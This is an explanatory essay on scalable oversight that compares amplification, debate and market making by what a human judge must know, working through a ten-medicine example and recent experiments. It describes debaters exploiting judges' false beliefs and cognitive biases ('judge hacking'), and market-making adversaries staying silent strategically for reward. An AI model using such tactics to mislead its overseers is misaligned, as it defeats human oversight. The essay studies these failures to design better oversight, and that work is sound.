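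A person can also check an answer without being able to find it. Anyone who knows arithmetic can calculate a proposed continued fraction to many decimal places and compare the result with the number it is supposed to equal. That isn't a proof, but it would expose most wrong guesses. A pretrained X could therefore supply the insight while the people in the tree do the checking. This works well for mathematics, where guesses are usually easy to test, but poorly for skills learned from many examples, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is frail, because those judgments may have no short test.

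### Who finds the decisive question

Christiano and colleagues think the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each one, while in debate the answers come from a debater trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. This also affects who has to find the subquestions. A debater who says that 31 dominoes can't cover the damaged chessboard can start with the colours, and the judge then only has to count squares. In amplification, if H asks a copy of X about one position of the first domino, the copy will answer that question and has no reason to mention colour.

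A judge who doesn't know what matters in a field is therefore better off in debate than in amplification, if the opponent does know. If a transit plan ignores the interest on the city's debt, a capable opponent can win by pointing this out. H can get some of the same benefit in amplification by asking a copy to criticise a draft answer. A copy that has learned only from H will tend to miss what H misses, but a pretrained copy may think of more.

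On the other hand, H has more reason to trust a copy of X than a judge in debate has to trust the debaters. Debaters are trained to win. A judge who lacks a fact hears a confident assertion from each side, and one side may have chosen its words to mislead. A copy of X that has learned to imitate careful answers has no such incentive. H can trust it much as people trust a colleague, but the copy still can't help if it has never seen the patient's test results.

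### The ten medicines as a tree

For the patient with ten medicines, the smallest questions cover three facts about each of the 45 pairs, or 135 facts in total. Another 45 judgments, one for each pair, combine the three answers to decide whether the pair is dangerous. A further 23 judgments combine the results in groups of up to three, with 15 judgments at the first level, then 5, 2 and 1. The whole tree contains 135 + 45 + 23 = 203 small judgments.

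The hurried pharmacist has time for only three checks, and no copy of the pharmacist in this tree needs more. Each copy at the bottom settles one fact. Every other copy reads at most three replies and reports either whether all three conditions hold for a pair or whether any pair in a group is dangerous. The tree gives the right answer without needing two capable debaters, but it takes 203 judgments where debate took one.

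In training, these judgments would build up over six stages. X would first learn to answer single questions, then to judge single pairs, then groups of three, nine and 27 pairs, and finally all 45. After enough patients, X could learn from the pharmacist's answers that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of colchicine. It would still have to look at each new patient's file to find out whether their kidneys work.

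The pharmacist must also ask about everything that matters. If the pharmacist forgets to ask about the dangerous pair, the tree's final answer will be that the list is safe, and no reply in the tree will look wrong. In a debate, the accuser would name the forgotten pair. If the pharmacist doesn't know that the kidneys matter and asks only the other two questions about each pair, the safe pairs that fail only on the kidneys will look dangerous. Every safe pair fails on exactly one of its three facts, so if the failures are evenly divided, a safe list will produce 15 false alarms.

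The logician knows the rule about the three facts, so the logician's copies can make all 68 combining judgments without error, but they can't answer any of the 135 questions at the bottom. If they say so, the tree's final output is "don't know". If they guess by tossing coins, each pair has a 1/8 probability of being marked dangerous, and the chance that the final output is "safe" is (7/8)⁴⁵, or about 0.25 per cent, whatever the patient is taking.

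A pretrained model could probably answer many of the 90 questions about how the medicines behave, but the logician couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The model also couldn't answer the 45 questions about this patient's kidneys without seeing the file.

A logician with the patient's file and a reliable reference book could do as well as the pharmacist, unlike the logician in the original case. One copy would find the patient's creatinine level in the file, another would look up what creatinine is and what level is normal, and a copy above them in the tree would compare the two levels. Each unfamiliar word would add a few more questions to the tree, which matters little to someone with unlimited time.

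## What must the human know in market making?

In market making, the human reads arguments chosen by an adversary and reports a belief. The human doesn't have to think of subquestions, as in amplification, or pick a winner, as in debate. The models train on the reported beliefs, so gaps in the human's knowledge affect what the models learn to predict.

### The two losses

For a yes-or-no question, the market maker M predicts the probability that the human will finally assign to "yes". Let pₜ be this prediction after t arguments, and let p* be the probability the human actually reports at the end. In *AI safety via market making*, the adversary Adv can query M before choosing each argument and may push the prediction in either direction.

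The losses, which training tries to make as small as possible, can be written as

Loss of M at step t = −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ)

Loss of Adv at step t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is smallest when its prediction equals the human's final report, and Adv's is smallest when its argument shifts M's prediction as much as possible. M makes no further prediction after the last step, so the human's report can be used to measure the final shift.

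Suppose the question is again whether to go to Bali, and the human finally reports 70 per cent.

| Latest argument | M's prediction | M's loss | Shift caused by the next argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| The passport won't arrive in time | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | 0.70 | 0.61 | None left to make |

Even the best prediction has a loss of 0.61, because the human isn't certain. If similar questions keep coming up, M can reduce its loss by predicting about 0.70 from the start, before anyone has mentioned passports. A fully trained M would therefore immediately predict the belief the human would reach after hearing everything relevant. This is why the developers keep M and discard Adv.

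Katja Grace had earlier proposed getting the truth from a liar by paying for any information that changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because the liar would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger responds by requiring both models to be *myopic*, so that each tries to reduce only its loss at the current step. A myopic adversary has no reason to save anything for later, so it puts everything that pushes in its chosen direction into one argument.

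### A market that settles on a belief

Hubinger got the idea by thinking about a trader who can influence the event they are betting on. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" costs 80 cents, and a "no" share costs 20 cents. A trader who knows an argument that will lower the probability of "yes" to 30 per cent can buy "no" shares and make the argument. Each share will then be worth 70 cents, a profit of 250 per cent. If the price of "yes" stays at 80 cents while such traders are looking for opportunities, presumably no available argument would move it much.

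An ordinary prediction market eventually pays out according to what happened. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) notes that an earlier scheme, which rewarded people for how far their information moved market prices, works only where the true outcome becomes known. Market making avoids this restriction by paying out according to the human's belief, so neither loss contains the true answer. If the human can't learn how an unseen coin landed and reports 50 per cent, a prediction of 50 per cent is perfect, whichever side is up.

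*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for markets that settle on the evidence traders submit. A trader in such a market can have one belief about the event and another about how the market will resolve, and the payout depends on the resolution. Similarly, M may have learned from its training data that a treatment works, but if the human will end up doubting that, M has to predict the human's doubt.

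Hubinger hopes that the human's belief after hearing every potentially convincing argument will be a good one. That depends as much on the human as on the arguments. A commenter on the proposal asked what would happen if an educated person in 1690 had to answer the question "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People have argued about it ever since without settling every part of it. If training always stopped after a fixed number of arguments, M would learn to predict what this person believed at that point, which might depend mostly on their background beliefs and psychology. Hubinger would instead continue until the predictions converged, but couldn't say what M would do with a question that took longer to settle than any in its training.

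Even a settled belief may be false. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Letting the human look things up therefore doesn't guarantee that their belief will move closer to the truth.

### Adding up a list of numbers

Rohin Shah objects that a debate judge need only identify the better argument, while a market-making judge must reach the right conclusion. To make this precise, suppose the question is what N numbers add up to, and each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum.

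The list 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6, 8 adds up to 36. In a debate, Alice falsely claims 37, with 17 for the first half and 20 for the second. Bob accepts the 17 and contests the 20, and they keep halving the disputed part, as in the debate about counting primes, until the judge looks at a single number. For a list of N numbers, this takes log₂ N splits, which is three for eight numbers and ten for 1,024.

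In market making, the adversary could state that the second half adds up to 19, but the human would have no reason to believe it. The human can rely only on two-number sums they have checked, so the arguments have to build the total one addition at a time: 3 + 5 = 8, 2 + 7 = 9, 8 + 9 = 17, and so on. Summing eight numbers takes seven additions, and summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023.

The difference arises because market making has no opponent committed to the opposite answer, so the human has to check everything the conclusion depends on. In debate, when Bob accepts 17 for the first half, the judge can rely on that figure because Bob would have gained by exposing a mistake.

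Neither debate nor market making helps a human who can't read one of the numbers. A lying debater can put the whole error in that number, and the human in market making ends up with a total that leaves the number out. But if the human can read every number and is only short of time, debate is far more efficient than market making.

Shah compares market making to the complexity class NP, whereas debate reaches PSPACE. A "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. In market making, the adversary finds the witness and the human checks it. A "no" answer need not have a short witness. For example, one pair of factors shows that a number is composite, but showing that a combination lock has no working code may require trying every code.

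### Citing the market maker's own predictions

Hubinger replied that the human doesn't need to check the whole sum if arguments can cite what M predicts on other questions. The human decides in advance to listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M predicts x for the first half and y for the second, and x + y = z.

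Suppose M predicts 40 for the list of eight numbers but 17 and 19 for its halves. The adversary points this out in one argument, the human adds 17 and 19, and the report is 36. M's prediction of 40 now has a high loss. The adversary can exploit any predictions in this way except the correct ones. M must be right about single numbers, then about pairs, which depend on single numbers, then about lists of four, and so on. Once M is right about all shorter lists, one argument is enough for a list of any length.

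The human now combines two answers instead of checking a conclusion, much as in amplification. Hubinger generalised the method in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* from sums to any computation a machine carries out step by step. M answers questions about single steps, such as which symbol is at position j after step i. The human reads an argument deriving this symbol from M's predictions about the previous step, and checks only that this one step follows the machine's rules. Even if a computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a step's number has only about 100 binary digits, so the human can still read the question.

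Market making in this form reaches EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. If arguments may also contain pointers, references to texts too long for the human to read in full, it reaches every problem that a computer can decide. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later showed that ordinary amplification can also reach EXP without pointers, although market making had at first appeared more powerful than amplification.

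These results describe what the human could trust if M were already optimal, which Hubinger explicitly distinguishes from being able to verify M's answers. They also assume that the human can settle the smallest questions and ignores every argument that isn't of an approved kind. In the sum, the smallest question is what a single number is, which the human can answer by looking. If the smallest question is how a patient's kidneys are working and the human can't find out, M learns to predict whatever the human would guess, and every larger answer built on that prediction depends on the guess.

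Ignoring other arguments may be hard as well. Shah imagines that the adversary claims to have picked two of 100 numbers at random, 20 and 30, and estimates the total as 25 × 100 = 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, and the human can confirm that both numbers are on the list, but doesn't know how the adversary chose them. Hubinger expects that another argument could counter this one, for example an argument that includes M's prediction that the human shouldn't trust the first one. That example works only if M's prediction about trust is reliable.

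### When predictions support each other

Shah's main worry about the reply was that M's predictions could support each other in a circle. Suppose M predicts that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. Both are false, but each implies the other. The adversary can defend each prediction by citing the other, and the human will find each inference valid. Anyone can see the mistake in numbers this small, so Shah asks the reader to imagine equations so long that the human can check the algebra but not the values.

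The proof for sums avoids this because every argument cites shorter lists, so the chain of arguments must end at a number the human can see. Hubinger thought a human could in principle arrange this for any question a computer can answer, but Shah replied that people couldn't do so in practice. Another commenter suggested that direct calculations would usually be more convincing than roundabout ones. If M is right that all but the last number add up to 143, and the last is 12, the human will find 143 + 12 = 155 more natural than an argument that subtracts from a longer list. Correct predictions would then spread from short lists to long ones during training. The commenter acknowledged that this is less natural where no question is obviously simpler than another.

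In such cases the human needs to know which claims depend on which. Suppose M predicts that a dose is safe because the patient's kidneys are working well, and that the kidneys are working well because the patient tolerates the dose. A doctor would break the circle by asking for a kidney test, whose result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the dose. Someone who doesn't know that such a test exists may think the two claims support each other.

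Amplification has the same weakness. In Shah's example, one person has to work out 100 + 100 and asks another for 2 × 100. The second person asks a third for 100 + 100, and the third, with nobody left to ask, answers 150. The answer passes back up the chain unchanged. A longer chain doesn't help if people keep swapping one question for the other, because the answer still comes from whoever is last. The people lower down can't see that their question has already appeared higher up.

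In debate, both sides can see the path the argument has taken, so an opponent can point out that a claim has come back to support itself. This fails if the circle is longer than the debate. Shah hoped that such a debate would at least end in a stalemate, or that the honest debater could win by saying early that there wasn't enough time to settle the question. Another participant in the discussion proposed making debaters give up some of their score each time they take a disputed claim further. An honest debater would accept that loss to reach a point the judge can settle. A debater with only a circular argument would keep losing score without reaching one, or would stop, and the judge would ignore the unsupported claim.

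This gives debate an advantage in detecting circles, but the judge must still be able to settle something outside them. If the only evidence outside the circle is a kidney test that nobody can show the judge, the honest debater can't help the judge settle the question.

### A thousand coins

Shah also used coins to show how a human's expectations can stand in for facts. Suppose M and the adversary can see 1,000 coins, and the human has to say how many landed heads. Each argument reveals one coin. The human counts the heads among the coins revealed and assumes that half of the rest are heads:

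Reported number = heads seen + (coins not seen) / 2

Suppose there are 700 heads and the process stops after ten coins. The human reports 10 + 495 = 505 if the adversary reveals only heads, 495 if it reveals only tails, and 502 if it reveals a representative sample of seven heads and three tails. Whatever the adversary does, the report stays within five of 500, because the human assumes that 495 of the unrevealed coins are heads. Even if M could see all 700 heads, it would still have to predict about 500 to keep its loss low.

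A human who knew that the coins might be biased could instead estimate 700 from seven heads in ten. But that estimate is sound only if the ten coins were chosen at random. An adversary that reveals ten heads would lead the same person to estimate 1,000. To use partial evidence well, the human needs to know something about the unseen facts and how the adversary chose what to show.

The example also led Shah to doubt that training would settle on the truth, even with unlimited data and very capable models. Each revealed coin moves the human's answer by half a head, so an adversary that keeps revealing coins unpredictably earns a reward at every step. If M always predicted the final answer correctly from the start, the adversary would earn nothing. It could do better by sometimes revealing a coin and sometimes staying silent, so that M couldn't tell which arguments the human would see.

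Hubinger answered that an adversary behaving this way wouldn't be myopic in the intended sense. A myopic adversary should treat M's current predictions as fixed and choose the best argument against them, without considering how its own habits had shaped M during training. Shah replied that the training procedure might still fail to reach the right answer, and considered testing this with a simple program. The disagreement matters if the human wants to draw conclusions from what the adversary leaves out.

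### What the experiments tested

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) was a small first attempt to build the system, with freely available language models playing the two roles. The models could follow the procedure, but Holmes didn't implement the training steps or evaluate whether the method worked.

Gho and colleagues ran the much larger experiment, pairing two instances of the same language model in each run. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five benchmarks covering common misconceptions, general knowledge and everyday moral judgments. The adversary, which they call the trader, had to write one sentence to move the first model's probability as far as possible "without making up information". They then compared the first model's final answer with its answer before hearing any arguments.

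Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in 22. The Qwen models gained the most, with average improvements of 6 to 10 per cent on each benchmark. The largest gain was 20 per cent, for a mid-sized Qwen model judging questions of justice, and the largest loss was 3.5 per cent. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models did worse on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues also found market making up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its starting point.

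No human took part in the experiment, so there was no human belief to predict. Gho and colleagues also departed from Hubinger's proposal by not training either model with the two losses, so the results can't show whether training would make M a good predictor or teach the adversary to mislead. They also acknowledge assuming good faith on both sides.

The stopping rule was also loose. A model that moved from 0.42 to 0.50 to 0.60 would count as settled even though its answer had changed.

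The most important limitation for a judge who lacks facts is that the same model played both roles. The adversary had no information that the first model lacked, so the gains probably came from making the model reconsider what it already knew. This is evidence that arguments can help with limited reasoning. Testing whether they can also make up for missing facts would require an adversary that knows something the judge doesn't, and a judge whose final belief M has to predict.

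### The ten medicines and the adversary's silence

For the patient with ten medicines, suppose the question is "Does this list contain a dangerous pair?" and the hurried pharmacist has time to check three facts. If clarithromycin and colchicine are dangerous together for this patient, the adversary can name the pair and list the three facts that make it dangerous. The pair and its three facts are a witness, because the pharmacist can confirm all three and report "yes" with confidence.

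To show that a list is safe, the adversary would have to name one failed condition for each of the 45 pairs. The pharmacist could check only three of these and would have to take the other 42 on trust. In debate, a single check was enough even for a safe list, because the accuser named one pair and the defender disputed one fact.

The pharmacist might try to get round this by reasoning from what the adversary doesn't say. It earns a reward for changing M's prediction, and a real dangerous pair would be very persuasive, so if it names none, perhaps there is none. Let d be the probability that a list is dangerous before anyone argues about it, and s the probability that the adversary stays silent when it is. If the adversary never makes a convincing case against a safe list, then

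P(dangerous | silence) = ds / (ds + 1 − d).

Suppose one list in five is dangerous, so d = 0.2. If the adversary stays silent about only 5 per cent of dangerous lists, silence reduces the risk from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If it stays silent about half of them, the risk is still 11 per cent. If it never names a pair, the pharmacist learns nothing from its silence and the risk remains 20 per cent.

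An adversary that fails to recognise dangerous pairs will have a high s. But a perfectly informed adversary may also stay silent, because its reward depends on how much M's prediction changes. If M already predicts that the pharmacist will answer "yes", naming the dangerous pair barely changes that prediction. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger accepts that the adversary earns no reward once M predicts correctly.

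The effect is easy to calculate when the adversary has one chance to speak. Suppose the list is dangerous, and the pharmacist reports 1 after confirming a dangerous pair and 0 after silence. Let r be M's prediction before the adversary's turn. The adversary earns 1 − r by naming the pair and r by staying silent, so it does better to speak when r is below 1/2 and to stay silent when r is above 1/2. M does best when r equals the proportion of such cases in which the adversary speaks. The only equilibrium is therefore for M to predict 1/2 and the adversary to speak half the time. The pharmacist then hears nothing about half of all dangerous lists and calls them safe.

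This adversary is myopic in Hubinger's sense because it takes M's prediction as given and considers only the current step. The calculation agrees with Shah's suspicion that the process's only stable outcome might be a mixture of strategies, which would give the true answer only some of the time.

Giving the adversary more chances to speak would help. By the same calculation, the probability that it stays silent for all k steps is 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for ten steps. But the procedure is also supposed to stop when M's predictions stop changing. With ten steps left, M would predict 0.999, and after one silence it would predict 0.998. If the procedure stopped there because the predictions seemed to have converged, the pharmacist would have heard nothing and would answer "no". The adversary could also name a harmless pair alongside the dangerous one, and the pharmacist might use all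 three checks on the harmless one.

So the pharmacist can't infer that a list is safe just because the adversary is capable and has named no pair. That inference is much stronger in debate, where the accuser always earns more by naming a real dangerous pair, whatever anyone predicted. A developer could give the market-making adversary a similar reward for every danger the pharmacist confirms, but the adversary would then be an accuser with a fixed side to argue.

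Hossain and colleagues address a related problem, that traders might withhold evidence. Their design makes it nearly optimal for traders to submit everything, partly by limiting how much selective submission can change a trader's expectation of the result. For example, if the market closes after 100 pieces of evidence, replacing one piece changes the share supporting any answer by at most one percentage point. This suits questions that depend on many small pieces of evidence, such as which of two language models is better at a task, but not questions about a list of medicines, where one dangerous pair matters more than 44 safe ones.

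Hubinger's version with citations is a better way to show that the list is safe. The adversary can argue that M predicts no dangerous pair among the first 23 pairs and none among the other 22, so the whole list is safe. Each group splits again, and after at most six splits only single pairs remain. The pharmacist has time to check all three facts about a single pair without help, so the adversary's silence no longer matters at that level. M can learn from those answers and then from larger groups, as in amplification. The pharmacist needs to know the three conditions and to understand that a list is safe when both of its parts are.

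The logician can follow that reasoning too, but can't tell whether any particular pair of drugs is harmful. In the basic version, the adversary names clarithromycin and colchicine and states the three facts. The logician knows that the adversary could have said the same about a harmless pair, so it keeps reporting 20 per cent, the reasonable estimate at the start. M soon learns to predict 20 per cent for every patient. No argument changes that prediction, so the process converges at once.

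An argument that cites M's prediction about this patient's kidneys doesn't help the logician either, because that prediction is only a forecast of what the logician would say about them.

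## What happens when the human's answer is wrong, not missing?

The antibiotic clarithromycin slows the breakdown of colchicine, but azithromycin, a related antibiotic, has little such effect. A pharmacist who knows only about clarithromycin's effect may assume that azithromycin does the same. If a debate ends on this point, the pharmacist will give a quick, confident and wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" or looking it up.

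False belief is a third deficit, beside missing facts and limited reasoning. A judge who knows that a fact is missing can decline to answer or ask someone else, but a judge with a false belief sees no reason to do either, and further reasoning only builds on the mistake. Confidence is at best a partial guide to whether a verdict is correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among those who had read a debate, 61 per cent of verdicts were correct, rising to 75 per cent for verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

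### Slips and settled mistakes

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving (2025) models the human as a function H: X → ΔY. The function takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because the same person may answer differently on different days.

A *random error* is a slip, such as the pharmacist misreading a number they would read correctly on another day. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most slips. In a *systematic error*, the most common answer is wrong, so repetition doesn't help. The only way to avoid the error is to reach the conclusion through different questions.

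Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a model trained to imitate human answers can average out their unsystematic errors but can't otherwise improve on the answers.

In debate, a dishonest debater also has a reason to look for the judge's systematic errors. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time and its mistakes were spread over many digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time, but the lies that succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit, so the honest debater could not show the judge a black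 spot where an 8 would have been white.

These debaters could test their moves on the judge in advance, whereas debaters in training have to learn the judge's weaknesses from its verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite recent work by Wells and colleagues in which this happened. Training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

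### A 1 per cent error rate

Suppose the hurried pharmacist in the ten-medicine case has a 1 per cent chance of holding a false belief about each of the 135 facts, independently of the others, and both debaters know which beliefs are false.

If every pair is safe, each pair fails on exactly one fact, so there are 45 false facts in all. A dishonest accuser needs the pharmacist to believe just one of them. The accuser names that pair, the defender disputes the false fact, and the pharmacist says it is true. The probability that the accuser has such a pair to name is

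1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36 per cent.

If one pair is dangerous, an honest accuser names it, and a dishonest defender can dispute only the three true facts about it. The pharmacist has a 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, chance of being wrong about at least one of them.

The figure of 36 per cent is high because the accuser can choose which pair to raise. If the pharmacist's errors were random slips, the accuser couldn't predict them, and only 1 per cent of verdicts would be wrong. With fixed false beliefs, the share of wrong verdicts grows as the list gets longer. Twenty medicines make 190 pairs, which raises the share from 36 to 85 per cent.

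The first remedy Irving and colleagues suggest is a majority vote of several judges. If three judges have independent false beliefs, the probability that at least two are wrong about a given fact is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The accuser's chance then falls from 36 to about 1.3 per cent. If all three hold the same false beliefs, the accuser's chance stays at 36 per cent.

| Who judges the disputed fact | Safe list called dangerous | Honest accuser loses |
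|---|---|---|
| One judge, random slips | 1% | 1% |
| One judge, fixed false beliefs | 36% | 3% |
| Three judges, independent false beliefs | 1.3% | 0.09% |
| Three judges, about half of each one's errors shared | 20% | 1.5% |
| Three judges, identical false beliefs | 36% | 3% |

When about half of each judge's errors are shared, adding more judges barely helps. Even a thousand judges would leave the figure at 20 per cent, because a vote removes only the errors they don't share.

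### How independent are real judges?

Models that stand in for human judges often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, errors within juries each made up of a single Qwen3 model had a correlation between 0.944 and 0.972, where 1 would mean that the jurors always erred together. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

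People can share errors too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. A panel of a hundred of them would have voted for it by a large majority.

The open questions in *Cognitive Science*, AISI's research agenda on human judgment, include pooling people's ratings and weighting them by confidence. In early evidence from Carro and colleagues, groups that voted were right 43.1 per cent of the time before reading debates and 62.5 per cent after. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

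The debate mattered as much as the vote, because voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, and individuals in the basic debate condition were right only 41.3 per cent of the time at first. If three independent judges are each right that often, their majority is right only 37 per cent of the time. Reading the debate raised individual accuracy to 57.6 per cent, which would make a majority of three such judges right 61 per cent of the time.

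### When every leaf counts

Amplification has no accuser to search for the pharmacist's false beliefs, but its answer depends on all 135 leaves. Suppose each leaf answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the people above combine the answers perfectly. A safe pair looks dangerous if the answer about its false fact is wrong and the other two are right. The probability of this is 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.98 per cent. Over 45 pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is again about 36 per cent.

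Here, random slips do as much damage as false beliefs. Having independent judges vote at every leaf could bring the figure down to 1.3 per cent, but this takes 405 answers, compared with three in debate.

Training can remedy slips with less work, because the model X learns the usual answer from many sessions. But it also learns the pharmacists' false beliefs. If they wrongly think azithromycin slows the breakdown of colchicine, X will repeat this for every patient who takes both. The copy of X that combines the results receives only a short reply, which contains nothing to reveal the error, though a pharmacist who saw the whole file might have questioned it.

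Market making also handles slips better than confident errors. If the pharmacist would report "yes" on 99 occasions out of 100, the market maker's best prediction is 99 per cent, so the slip hardly matters. But if the pharmacist is certain that a harmless pair is dangerous, the market maker minimises its loss by predicting that certainty.

The adversary may still correct the mistake, for example by quoting the manufacturer's information on azithromycin. If this convinces the pharmacist, the market maker learns to predict the corrected belief. Otherwise, its predictions settle on the false belief.

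### Believable conclusions and persuasive wording

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." It is invalid, because dogs also need water and are not flowers. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. This bias can cause errors on the kind of leaf that seemed safest for a judge who doesn't know the subject, where the judge checks the form of an inference.

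Irving and colleagues worry about a debate in which Alice opens with a false statement the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since the debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may never get to establish those premises.

One proposal is to give more weight to people who judge well, since tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who resists belief bias. Instructions may also help, because people score higher on science tests when the wording directs them to what is known instead of what they believe. Capable debaters would try to weaken or strengthen the judge's bias, which helps only if weakening it is easier.

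Carro and colleagues measured an encouraging improvement after debates, which corrected more beliefs than they reversed. Some participants had begun by believing, for example, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Even so, more than two in five verdicts after a debate were wrong. The researchers also instructed the model Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs, and its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after the debates. This is weaker evidence about belief, because the model may partly have been following its instructions.

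A debater can also induce errors through wording alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a tactic designed to exploit a bias: anchoring the judge on early information, arguing at greater length, using logical fallacies or adding jargon. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish the effect of any one tactic, and the researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models. Only 30 per cent of participants identified the side using the tactic, and they chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other participants.

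### Letting one debater overwrite some answers

Nobody can list in advance all the questions that people get wrong, so Irving proposes assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob also chooses a rule that may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate would consult the human on a rejected question, Bob can replace the human's answer with anything he likes.

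If Alice's case for a false claim relies on the human's mistakes, Bob can reject exactly those questions and supply the right answers. But he can also replace correct answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins only if her argument survives any set of changes that Bob's rule allows. As with robust computations and stable arguments, this requirement favours conclusions with some margin, such as a claim supported by two thirds of the relevant studies, over those that rest on a majority of one.

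The ten-medicine example has no such margin. With μ uniform over the 135 facts and ε at 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite one fact. If only one pair is dangerous and Alice says the list is dangerous, he denies one of that pair's three facts. If the list is safe and Alice says so, he names a pair that fails only one condition and declares that condition true. Alice can't establish her conclusion in either case. If two pairs were dangerous, she could name the one whose facts he hadn't changed.

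Bob's rule has to cover so many questions that he can't write it out. Irving would save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff answers "Would you reject this question?" from the same saved state each time, so his answers are consistent, much as in cross-examination. Asking him random questions from μ tests whether he rejects too many. The weakness is that Cliff must have worked out a whole strategy in advance.

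The main difficulty is choosing μ. It could be a *natural* distribution, such as the questions pharmacists meet at work, or the *induced* distribution of questions on which trained debaters actually end. The two may differ greatly, because debaters can steer towards the small share of natural questions that people get wrong. In the safe list above, the pharmacist was wrong about 1 per cent of all facts but about 36 per cent of the facts on which a well-informed accuser would end the debate. Developers can observe the induced distribution, but they still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on it.

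A broad natural distribution also causes trouble for honest debaters. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai imagined replacing the human with a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any program will eventually stop. Suppose the debate is about one program, Alice can't settle the matter herself, and ε applies to all possible programs. The programs relevant to that one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers on all of them. Alice then loses even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Similarly, if a pharmacist might have to judge 100,000 facts and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite 1,000 of them, enough to cover all 135 facts about one patient.

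Dai also asked how anyone could set ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, but people's real error rate may be higher.

Bob's rule classifies questions, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge may answer the same question correctly when it is put plainly and wrongly after a persuasive speech, so these errors don't belong to a fixed set of questions.

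### A good check badly carried out

A false claim can get past a reviewer because the check was weak or because the reviewer made a mistake in applying it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give these two failures separate rates. One AI system makes a claim, and a human checks details of it, rejecting the claim if any check fails. Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the human performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a badly performed check always passes, so the probability that a false claim passes one check is at most

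1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose a check exposes half of all false claims and the human performs it correctly 99 per cent of the time. A false claim then has at most a 50.5 per cent chance of passing one check and at most a 3.3 per cent chance of passing five. If the AI answers every request adequately, a true claim has at least a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) of passing all five.

Weaker checks make this trade-off much worse. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements. The organiser checks one at random each time and gets 90 per cent of checks right. To keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5 per cent, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks, and each is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. The pharmacist would face the same problem even with time to check all 45 pairs. If each check carries a 1 per cent risk of error, the pharmacist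 would miss a single dangerous pair only 1 per cent of the time, but would clear a safe list only 64 per cent of the time.

This model handles occasional slips better than false beliefs. The rate c must hold for each question, whatever the AI has said so far. A pharmacist who is wrong about azithromycin gets that check wrong every time, so c is zero for that question and a pass gives no evidence that the answer is right. An average accuracy of 99 per cent therefore doesn't justify setting c to 0.99. An AI could also give accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check.

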